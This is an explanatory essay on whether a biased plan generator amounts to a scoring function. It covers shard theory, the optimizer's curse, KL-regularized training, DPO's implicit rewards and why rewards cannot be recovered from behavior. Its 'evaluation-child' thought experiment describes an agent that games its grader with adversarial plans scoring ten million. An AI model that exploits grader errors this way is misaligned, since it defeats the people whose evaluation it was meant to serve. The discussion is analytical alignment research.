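# Whether a biased plan generator is a scoring function under another name

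## Two places where a preference can enter planning

To plan, an agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, has to generate candidate plans and choose one to act on. A preference can enter at either step. The agent can rate some plans above others once it has thought of them, or it can be disposed to think of some plans rather than others in the first place. In 2022 this difference became a point of dispute in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because a proposal called shard theory based a claim about safety on it. The dispute is about whether these are two different ways of having a preference or the same one described differently.

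Two cooks, Ruth and Omar, each have a vegetarian guest coming to dinner. Ruth opens a book of a thousand recipes, scores each one for how well it would suit the evening, with a heavy deduction for meat, and makes the one with the highest score. Omar has cooked without meat for twenty years. He thinks of three dishes, all meatless, and makes the lentil stew because it seems fine. If lentil stew also gets Ruth's highest score, both guests eat the same dinner and can't tell from it where the preference against meat entered the planning. Ruth applied the preference when she scored finished recipes, whereas it acted earlier for Omar, by affecting which recipes he thought of.

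A plan, written x, is a complete sequence of steps that an agent could carry out. For a language model, the steps are tokens, the word fragments it writes one after another. A generator proposes plans, and a grader (also called an evaluator, verifier or reward model) takes a plan and returns a score. Most real agents have both. Ruth's marking scheme is a grader. Omar's habits of thought are a generator, but he also has a rudimentary grader, since he checks that the stew "seems fine" before he starts chopping.

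Omar will not think of the same dish every evening, so it is natural to describe his generator as a probability distribution over plans. Suppose that the first dish to occur to him is lentil stew on 60 percent of evenings, mushroom pie on 30 percent, an omelette on 9.9 percent and roast chicken on 0.1 percent. His vegetarianism shows up in the low probability of chicken. A language model also defines a probability distribution, since it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. The distribution describes what a generator tends to produce, but not how it does so.

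Omar's failure to think of chicken could be part of his vegetarianism or only a symptom of it. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz takes up a similar question in *Locating values in the space of possibilities*. Aronowitz argues that in people, the state space is part of the cognitive basis of valuing. A state space is the representation that divides the world and an agent's actions into the coarse states and options among which the agent decides. According to Aronowitz, the view that values come first and the state space merely reflects them rests on assumptions about where state spaces come from that don't hold for human cognition. A state space is cruder than a generator, since it fixes what the options are without giving each a probability. Still, if Aronowitz is right, looking only at how people judge the options already in front of them would miss part of what they value.

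### What shard theory claims

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, builds this idea into its definition of a value. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes human values as "shards". These are influences on decision-making that are formed by reinforcement events and activated by context. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and the thoughts that led to the moment, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, grow stronger and generalize. After enough such episodes, the person has a shard that influences their decisions in situations involving friends.

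Turner's favorite example is valuing candy, which on this account means having thousands of small rules at work in one's thinking. One rule might make getting candy a subgoal if hunger is high, blood sugar is low and the plan now forming could lead past some candy. If one of these rules were deleted, the person would still value candy in the ordinary sense. The person also need not have any internal number that rises with the amount of candy in a plan. Turner therefore calls the idea of literally maximizing such a value a type error, the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object.

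The definition matters because Turner was arguing against a design found in many proposals for aligning AI. These proposals pair an actor, which proposes plans, with a grader, which rates them, and aim for an actor whose only motivation is to find the plans that the grader rates highest. Turner calls planning with this motivation grader-optimization. A values-executor, by contrast, has values that influence which plans it considers and accepts, but those values are not the quantity it maximizes.

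An agent can use a grader without being a grader-optimizer. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, and Turner does not object to that. The problem would arise if the person's only goal were to find the plan they would rate as the most fun, because a plan that tricked them into a high rating would then serve that goal as well as a plan that was fun. The distinction concerns how the finished agent thinks, regardless of whether its trainers graded it during training.

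The argument relies mainly on a thought experiment about two children. A mother wants her child, who has been goofing off at school, to work hard and behave well. In one version, she gets him to care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. In the other, she gets him to care about working hard and behaving well. Call the first evaluation-child and the second value-child. They act much alike while they are young. But evaluation-child plans by consulting a mental model of his mother and choosing whatever it rates highest, and the model has quirks. If his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, for example, the model might rate plans that involve time near the gym teacher a little too high, and he drifts toward those plans. Much later, when he is far more intelligent than his mother, he discovers that drawing a certain pattern of scribbles on a blackboard while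 tilting his head makes the model return ten million, where it used to return eight or nine. By his own standard, this is an excellent plan. Value-child would reject it, because he drops plans that he foresees would leave him idle, and scribbling on a blackboard is not hard work.

### The optimizer's curse

The gym teacher and the blackboard are invented examples of a known statistical effect. An agent that estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will, on average, overestimate its pick, because an option can rank first either by being good or by having an estimate that happens to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their illustration, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer’s curse*, has three options that are each worth exactly zero. The agent's estimate of each contains a random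 error that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. No estimate is biased upward, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the agent expects to gain 0.85 on average and gains nothing. With thirty options the overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who published on the same effect with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse lies in the inflated estimate and that the optimizer need not be making bad decisions. In Smith and Winkler's example, all three options are worth the same, so no choice among them could be a mistake. Bad decisions appear when the errors are larger for some options than for others. If the example also includes an option worth one, whose value the agent knows exactly, and the other three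 are worthless with noisy estimates, the agent passes over the good option about 40 percent of the time. Considering more options makes the agent choose worse, and with thirty worthless options it passes over the good one more than 99 percent of the time.

Smith and Winkler also offered a remedy. The agent starts with a prior belief about how much the true values of such options vary, then moves each estimate toward the average of that prior, moving noisier estimates further. An agent that knew the thirty noisy options were nearly all worthless would shrink their estimates almost to zero and choose the good one. But the remedy depends on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs about the options and about its own errors, and a wide enough search will tend to find options where those beliefs are wrong.

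Turner claims that grader-optimization causes the curse in its strongest form, as does any search for the top-scoring plan among all possible plans, whatever the agent's motive. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the grader almost certainly gets at least one of them wildly wrong. Making the grader smarter does not obviously help. If the task is to produce diamonds, for example, the grader might be a group of enhanced humans who think about each plan for five thousand years before writing down how many diamonds it would yield. Turner expects that some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking until they stopped early and wrote down an enormous number. He put a probability of about 95 percent on nobody training a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence.

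The bell-curve arithmetic alone does not support a conclusion that strong. If errors follow a bell curve, the best-looking of a million worthless options is overrated by less than five standard deviations on average, which is bad but hardly catastrophic. Turner's argument needs errors that are very rare and very large, like the scribbles that turn an eight into ten million. That seems a fair assumption for graders made of people or neural networks, but it is not part of the curse as Smith and Winkler described it.

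Turner argues that a values-executor is better off because its values steer the search, and so do not have to withstand it. Value-child does not search for the plan that would most excite his regard for hard work. That regard helps determine which plans come up, which of them he pursues and what he thinks about next. He can still make mistakes, and Turner grants that an adversary could show him a deceptive plan, but he has no reason to look for one. If he can foresee that a line of thought would end with him fooling himself, he has a reason to avoid it, since fooling himself would not get any work done. Turner thinks ordinary planning is protected in the same way. A researcher choosing among three projects may be grumpy while considering the best one and so pass it over, which is a real but modest loss.

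Much of the protection in this story comes from the generator, which seldom proposes the disastrous plans that would score well if evaluated. Turner concludes that a value can be incomplete and imprecise and still guide an agent well, while a grader under maximization has to be right about every plan the search can reach. Turner does not conclude that values-executors are safe whatever their values, and an agent with bad values would pursue them competently.

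### The objection, and three questions inside it

The distinction between generating plans and scoring them is open to doubt, because a generator's probabilities can be converted into scores. Omar's generator gives lentil stew a probability of 0.6, mushroom pie 0.3, the omelette 0.099 and roast chicken 0.001. The natural logarithms of those numbers are about −0.5, −1.2, −2.3 and −6.9, and we can call them scores. A cook with no habits, who picks each dish with probability proportional to e raised to its score, will serve each one exactly as often as Omar thinks of it. The same conversion works for value-child. If his values make some plans more likely to come to mind, those plans have higher scores, and shard theory may have only renamed the grader. A standard identity in reinforcement learning makes the conversion exact from any starting distribution, and Turner's critics raised a related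 objection to Turner's sketch of a values-executor.

The arithmetic is correct. The two agents could be called the same in at least three senses, and what the arithmetic shows depends on which one is meant.

The objection is right about behavior, at least for a fixed list of dishes, because a cook who uses the logarithms as scores serves each dinner as often as the cook with the habits. But it is unclear how much the scores tell us about Omar. The four numbers would be the same whether he formed his habits because he cared about animals, disliked the smell of roasting meat, or grew up in a house where nobody cooked meat.

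Matching behavior does not show that two planners perform the same computation. Two sorting programs can return identical lists even though one takes a thousand times as long. Similarly, Ruth has to read a thousand recipes to find the dinner that Omar reaches after three ideas. Even if she could mark every recipe perfectly, she would not gain his ability to come up with dishes. Ruth also marks only complete recipes, whereas Omar works with unfinished plans and, with an onion already in the pan, needs some sense of what the dish can still become.

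**Do they fail in the same way under hard search?** Shard theory's claim about safety depends on this more than on anything else. Suppose one of the world's cookbooks contains a misprinted recipe that Ruth would give an extremely high mark but that would make everyone ill. The more books she reads, the more likely she is to find it, and when she finds it she will cook it. A few more of Omar's usual ideas are very unlikely to lead him to it. But if he starts going through ten thousand ideas a night and keeping whichever seems best, he is using his rough sense of what "seems fine" to grade them, and its errors can affect which dish he picks. How badly he does depends on how large those errors can be and how rarely his habits produce a dish that triggers one.

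## How a prior and a reward combine into one distribution over plans

The identity that turns habits into scores comes from a common way of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, which is a grader that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. They then adjust a language model so that its texts get high scores, and they usually penalize it for moving far from the distribution over texts that it started with. That starting distribution is the prior, π0, and the distribution that the model follows after the adjustment is its policy, π. This is KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and its aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

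E[r(x)] − β KL(π, π0)

Here E[r(x)] is the average reward of the plans that the policy produces. KL(π, π0) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the prior. It is the average, over plans drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the plan divided by the prior's. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The temperature, β, sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β gives reward more influence.

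Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on a few texts if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse" and point out that a better reward model would not prevent it. Even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, a language model that could write only one text would be of little use.

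### Deriving the best policy

A cook called Nadia habitually makes pasta on 70 percent of evenings, curry on 25 percent and a soufflé on 5 percent. Her guests' enjoyment gives her a reward of 0 for pasta, 1 for curry and 2 for the soufflé, and β is 1. If she keeps to her habits, her average reward is 0.35 and she has no penalty. If she makes the soufflé every night, her reward is 2, but the penalty is log(1/0.05), or about 3, so her total is about −1. Some other mix of dishes does better than both, and we can find the best one with a few lines of algebra.

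Write J(π) for the quantity to maximize, with both averages spelled out as sums over plans:

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π0(x)]

Take −β outside a single sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) {log[π(x)/π0(x)] − r(x)/β}

Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), the terms in the braces combine into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log{π(x) / [π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)]}

The expression in square brackets is positive for every plan that the prior can produce, but its values do not generally sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π*:

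Z = Σ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Now replace the square brackets with Z π*(x). The logarithm of Z is the same for every plan, so it comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The policy appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the only best policy, and its total is β log Z.

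*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by differentiating the objective with respect to each plan's probability while requiring the probabilities to sum to one. The formula follows from the objective, whatever the training method. Tan and Hong (2025) stress this in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* because several popular algorithms pursue the same objective by different means.

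For Nadia at β = 1, the formula multiplies 0.70 by 1, 0.25 by e and 0.05 by e squared. The products are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to Z = 1.75. Dividing each product by Z gives the policy in the fourth column of the table, whose total is log 1.75, or 0.56.

| Dish | Prior | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curry | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
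| Soufflé | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

Each extra unit of reward multiplies a dish's odds relative to another dish by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. As β shrinks toward zero, Nadia comes closer to making the soufflé every night, and as it grows, she goes back to her habits. At any β in between, two dishes with equal rewards keep their relative frequency from the prior.

### The reward as evidence

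Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior. The original language model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) acts as the likelihood, and the best policy is the posterior.

Subtracting 2 from each of Nadia's rewards makes them −2, −1 and 0. The best policy stays the same, because the subtraction multiplies every plan's weight by the same amount, and dividing by Z cancels that factor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that any bounded reward allows such a shift. At β = 1, exponentiating the shifted rewards gives 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which can serve as the probabilities that Nadia's guests would approve of each dish, with approval as the evidence. If she lets a dish come to mind by habit, keeps it with its probability of approval, and otherwise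 drops it and thinks again, she will go through a little over four ideas per dinner. Her policy will then be her habits conditioned on approval, and she will cook pasta 40 percent of the time, curry 39 percent and soufflé 21 percent.

Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The best policy at β = 1 is then the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

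This reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Training adjusts a network until its distribution is as close to the target as possible, which statisticians call variational inference. Nadia reaches the target by filtering, dropping ideas and thinking again without changing her habits. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, use a related but more efficient method on language models that they can query but not retrain. They run several attempts at a task in parallel, then repeatedly drop unpromising attempts and copy promising ones, using a small separate model to estimate how each will turn out. On simulated web shopping, science experiments and crafting tasks, this beat methods based on prompting. With enough computation at run time, it also beat agents trained by reinforcement learning. The target distribution is the same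 whether the preference is built into the generator or applied by a process that selects among its proposals.

Treating decisions as inference, usually called control as inference, is older than today's language models. The economics survey traces it to work by Emanuel Todorov, Hilbert Kappen and Brian Ziebart. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that a general form of the reinforcement learning problem is equivalent to exact inference when the world responds predictably to each action, but only to approximate, variational inference when the response is partly random. Randomness matters because conditioning on a good outcome also raises the probability of good luck. If Nadia's soufflés rise only half the time, they will have risen on far more than half of the evenings that end with delighted guests, but she can't plan on that higher rate. Text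 generation by itself avoids this problem because choosing a token always adds it to the text.

In this framework, the evidence is stipulated. Nobody has observed that a plan is "optimal", and the formula for the likelihood is chosen for convenience. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects that inference from exponentiated rewards can therefore give invalid and arbitrarily poor posteriors, and that agents built on it can do badly in simple tasks that require extended exploration. The objection doesn't affect the algebra, but it limits what the posterior means. Nadia knows the rewards, so she is certain that the soufflé is the best dish, and her 40, 39 and 21 percent are not her degrees of belief about which dish is best.

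Some alignment researchers also use the Bayesian reading. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of what text the world would produce, and look for safe ways to use it by conditioning it on well-chosen observations. They count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition the model, but they are unsure whether models trained on human feedback remain predictors.

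Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether the procedure should be called reinforcement learning at all. They argue that maximizing reward without the penalty makes language models degenerate, while other methods that bring a model close to a target distribution work comparably well without being reinforcement learning. In their view, the procedure succeeds because it matches the target, and calling it reinforcement learning is "just a redescription". The whole objective can be written as an average reward, but only by adding β log[π0(x)/π(x)] to each plan's score. The resulting score depends on the policy, so it falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the plan. Ruth's marking scheme differs because a recipe keeps the same mark however often she cooks it.

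Shard theory's critic says that a biased generator is really a grader. Conversely, Korbak and colleagues treat the grader as a way of specifying the distribution a generator should have. Both descriptions fit the same equation, so the equation can't be what makes one a more accurate account of an agent.

### From a policy back to a reward

The critic needs the formula in reverse, starting from a generator and ending with a score. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

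r(x) = β log[π(x)/π0(x)] + β log Z

If a policy π and a prior π0 both give every plan some probability, then π is the best policy for the reward β log[π(x)/π0(x)] plus any constant. Putting this reward into the forward formula cancels the prior and leaves π(x) times a constant factor, which the rescaling removes. The quantity β log[π(x)/π0(x)] is called the policy's implicit reward.

Nadia's policy at β = 1 gives implicit rewards of −0.56 for pasta, 0.44 for curry and 1.44 for the soufflé. Adding log Z (0.56) to each gives back the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Omar's scores in the first example were the logarithms of his probabilities. Up to a constant, these are his implicit rewards at β = 1 under a prior that gives all four dishes equal probability. A different prior would have given him different implicit rewards.

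In Nadia's case, the calculation recovers what her guests enjoyed. But as with Omar's scores, it would give the same numbers no matter how the policy arose, so finding an implicit reward isn't evidence that anyone trained the agent on a reward or that the agent uses one.

### Direct Preference Optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) put the backward formula to major practical use by training language models on human preferences without first building a reward model or using reinforcement learning.

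The obstacle was Z. For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible answer to a prompt, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10 to the power 470 texts of 100 tokens. But the data in this kind of training are comparisons, in which a person has seen two answers to the same prompt and picked one. A standard model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of picking answer A over answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

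P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Both rewards contain the same β log Z, because Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer. It cancels in the subtraction:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π(A)/π0(A)] − β log[π(B)/π0(B)])

Suppose one of Nadia's guests compares the soufflé with the curry. The implicit rewards differ by 1.44 − 0.44 = 1, so the model predicts the guest will choose the soufflé with probability σ(1), or 73 percent. This prediction does not require knowing that log Z was 0.56.

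Training adjusts π until these predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices, while π0 stays fixed as a copy of the model from before training. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, with more weight on pairs that the model's implicit rewards currently rank in the wrong order. Using implicit rewards loses no generality in principle, because two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of such rewards includes one of the form β log[π(x)/π0(x)].

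"Direct Preference Optimization" tests its method on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the method achieved a higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, at every distance from the prior. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged its summaries better than human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO.

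The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is true in the sense that a researcher can compute a score for a text from the finished model, by taking the log probability it gives the text and subtracting the log probability the frozen copy gives it. How well these scores rank new answers is a separate, empirical question. But the method adds no component that computes the score, and the model can write without it. Training on people's judgments of finished texts changed which texts the model tends to produce.

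### What the identity requires

The prior must give some probability to every plan that matters. If it gives a plan zero probability, the best policy never produces that plan, however large the reward, because exp(r(x)/β) multiplies zero. When working backward from the policy to the reward, a zero makes the logarithm infinite or undefined. Language models normally meet this condition because they give every token at least a minute probability.

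Z also has to be finite. It always is for a finite list of plans, but it can be infinite if plans can be any length. For example, suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to plans with one step, 1/4 to plans with two, 1/8 to plans with three and so on, and the reward equals the number of steps. At β = 1, the terms of Z grow by a factor of e/2 with each added step, so the sum is infinite and no best policy exists. Z is always finite if the reward has an upper limit.

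The most demanding assumption in practice is that the policy can be any distribution. A neural network can represent only some distributions, and the highest-scoring of these, the one with the smallest KL(π, π*), can still be quite unlike π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens match and 0 otherwise. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The policy, however, chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't directly match the last token to the first. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy would almost always produce a valid sequence, and would spread its probability over all nine roughly as the prior did. The trained policy put 97 percent of its probability on one sequence, which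 repeats the same token three times.

A policy that can represent the target distribution may still fail to reach it in training. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a model whose last token could depend on both earlier ones, and it also collapsed at low temperatures. Early in training, the steep gain from being correct pushed the policy toward a single valid sequence before it could get close to the target. Starting from a solution found at a higher temperature greatly reduced the collapse.

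Training a real network may not produce the distribution that the forward formula gives, but the backward formula still applies to whatever policy results. Dymetman's collapsed policy is exactly optimal for an implicit reward that scores one valid sequence far above the other eight, although the verifier scored all nine the same. The reward inferred from a trained model can therefore be quite different from the one used to train it.

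### Training without a KL penalty

Some recent training methods for reasoning models have no KL penalty. Dymetman cites work from 2025 that recommends dropping the penalty because it is unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning. These models typically learn from a verifier that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

When β is zero, the prior disappears from the objective. Suppose Nadia's guests accept curry and soufflé but send back pasta. Any policy that avoids pasta then has a perfect average reward, whatever the proportions of curry and soufflé. If β is instead positive and shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches one particular mixture, her old habits with pasta removed. Curry and soufflé keep their ratio of five to one, so she makes curry on 83 percent of evenings and soufflé on 17 percent. Dymetman calls this the filtered model,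 the policy closest to the prior among those that are always correct.

Training without a penalty might still end up near the filtered model, because the learner is rewarded only for plans it tries, and it tries the plans its prior makes likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this idea in *RL's Razor*. They trained 3-billion-parameter language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong rewards, with no KL penalty, to imitation of example answers. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had stayed closer to the originals and lost less of their earlier ability.

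Two differences between reinforcement learning and imitation might explain this. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and it also learns from wrong ones. To separate these effects, the researchers added one method that trains only on the model's own correct answers and another that trains on both good and bad answers from outside sources. They found that the model stayed close to where it started because it learned from its own answers.

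Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy. If the policy can be any distribution, this is the filtered model. The prior would then still shape the result without the penalty for departing from it, and the verifier would only remove the plans that fail.

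The theorem describes an idealized procedure that alternates between filtering the policy's own output and fitting the policy to what remains. Ordinary gradient steps can behave differently, as Nadia's case shows. Suppose each dish has an adjustable number, its probability is proportional to e raised to that number, and training increases the average reward by very small steps along the gradient. Each step raises an accepted dish's number in proportion to how often Nadia already makes that dish, so curry's number initially rises five times as fast as the soufflé's. By the time she avoids pasta on 99 percent of evenings, she makes curry on about 97 percent and soufflé on less than 2 percent. Curry is still the more likely of the two, as it was under her prior, but the ratio has grown from five to one to about sixty to one.

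Larger models show signs of the same narrowing. Dymetman points to growing evidence that language models trained on verifiable rewards become more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, sometimes falling below the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier models, and a model can stay close to the prior overall while losing the prior's rarer solutions.

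Restoring the penalty does not reliably fix this. *ARMOR* (2026) reports on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters that was trained, using one of the methods that omit the penalty, until just before its performance began to fall. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model then made performance deteriorate rapidly. A penalty for departing from the best version so far did not make training both stable and productive. *ARMOR* suggests that a policy can concentrate on a few outputs that are already likely under the reference model and incur only a small penalty. If Nadia makes nothing but curry, her KL divergence is only log 4, about 1.4.

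In other settings the penalty seems essential. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with rare rewards in which *GRPO*, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer relative to others on the same prompt, collapsed without the penalty, with errors rising as training went on. However, those models learned from scratch, and the penalty kept them close to their own recent behavior, so the result is more about training stability than about staying close to a pretrained prior.

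Without a penalty, the prior still influences which successful plans a model learns to produce, but the forward formula no longer predicts how often the model will produce each one. The backward formula still works because it needs only two distributions and a value of β. But that β no longer corresponds to anything in the training, so whoever computes the implicit reward has to choose its scale.

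## Why one generator fits many different scoring functions

Computing an implicit reward requires choosing a prior as well as a scale, and a different prior can reverse the ranking of the plans. Nadia's best policy at β = 1 was to make pasta on 40 percent of evenings, curry on 39 percent and soufflé on 21 percent. The table shows the implicit rewards of that policy under three priors, still at β = 1.

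| Dish | Nadia's policy | Prior: her old habits | Prior: equal probabilities | Prior: the policy itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0.40 | −0.56 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Curry | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Soufflé | 0.21 | 1.44 | −0.46 | 0 |

The soufflé scores highest when the prior is her old habits, because she makes it four times as often as she used to. Pasta scores highest when the prior gives every dish equal probability, because she makes it most often. Every dish scores zero when the prior is the policy itself. Each column of scores, combined with its own prior, gives the same probabilities for her dinners. Changing β only rescales the scores.

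There are many more than three possibilities. Pick any finite scores for the dishes, and the following prior makes them fit:

π0(x) = π(x) exp(−r(x)/β) / Σ π(x) exp(−r(x)/β)

Suppose the scores are 2 for pasta, 1 for curry and 0 for the soufflé, the reverse of what Nadia's guests enjoy. At β = 1, the formula then gives a prior of 13 percent pasta, 35 percent curry and 52 percent soufflé. So a cook who would make soufflés about half the time from habit alone, but whose guests liked pasta best, could serve the same mix of dinners as Nadia. If we know the policy and β, we can work out the scores from the prior or the prior from the scores, but we can't work out either from the policy alone.

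### Older versions of the problem

Statisticians had already met this problem in decision theory, where a prior is a set of beliefs about the world rather than a set of habits like Nadia's. For each act, a rational agent multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the act with the highest total. In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin proposed a deliberately weak set of axioms for rational behavior that still led to this rule but did not separate the utility from the prior. If the value of a result can depend on the state of the world, only the product of probability and utility affects what the agent does.

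For example, a homeowner who insures against floods may think a flood is unlikely but dread it. Another may put the odds of a flood twice as high and care half as much about everything that happens in one. Both will buy the same insurance if they are offered the same prices. In Nadia's case, the two factors are π0(x) and exp(r(x)/β). We can double one and halve the other for any dish without changing what she cooks.

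A related problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an agent's reward from its behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that many rewards fit even perfectly optimal behavior. A reward of zero for everything always fits, since every policy is optimal for it. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the behavior itself provides no evidence that the chosen reward is the right one.

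Rewards for single steps leave even more freedom. If hikers walking from one hut to another earn a point for each meter they climb and lose a point for each meter they descend, every route earns the same total, so the points don't favor any route. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) generalizes this. Each state can be assigned any number, called its potential. The best policy stays the same if the reward for each step is increased by the potential of the state reached minus the potential of the state left. (If later rewards are discounted, the potential of the state reached must be discounted too.) Apart from rescaling, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without more knowledge of the environment.

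This freedom, called potential shaping, remains even if we know the temperature and the prior. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for agents whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. For complete plans with the same starting point and a fixed potential at the end, shaping adds the same amount to every plan's total. It therefore leaves the differences between plans' totals unchanged and alters only how the reward is divided among the steps.

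Chance creates a more serious ambiguity. Suppose again that Nadia's soufflés rise half the time, and that making one has an average reward of 2. The reward might be 4 for a risen soufflé and 0 for a collapsed one, the reverse, or 2 either way. Her policy is the same in all three cases. Now she buys an oven in which soufflés rise 90 percent of the time. In the first case, the average reward rises to 3.6 and she makes soufflés more often. In the second, it falls to 0.4 and she makes them less often. In the third, it stays at 2 and she makes them as often as before. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave a reward inferred in one environment almost completely unconstrained in another where actions have different effects.

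Watching Nadia use both ovens would resolve this, because the two averages are enough to work out the two unknown rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) also found that combining behavior from several tasks reduces the ambiguity. But the calculation assumes that Nadia's habits and temperature stay the same when the oven changes. This is an assumption about how she plans, and her behavior may not be able to confirm it.

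### Separating what someone wants from how they plan

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what can be inferred about preferences without assumptions of this kind. It describes a person as a reward together with a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Nadia's planner would include her habits and her temperature.

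If the planner is unrestricted, every reward fits every policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and return the observed policy whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy completely, so more data would not help. More environments would not necessarily help either, because an unrestricted planner can respond to each new environment in any way.

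The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then construct three absurd explanations of any policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always returns the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
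- The person gets −1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The three absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can produce it with one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three.

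We also can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite. We could say that Nadia wants to please her guests and is fairly good at it, or that she wants to annoy them and is bad at it in exactly the way that produces the same behavior. Switching between these accounts takes one minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner, which adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

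Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify so much. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to say how much of each person's behavior is due to this bias. The results about simplicity also require a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible account has the shortest code. The argument about opposite rewards does not need the conjecture, because even if the sensible account were very simple, the account with the opposite reward would be nearly as simple.

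People nevertheless attribute preferences to one another all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observed behavior can supply them.

### Active inference puts preferences in the prior

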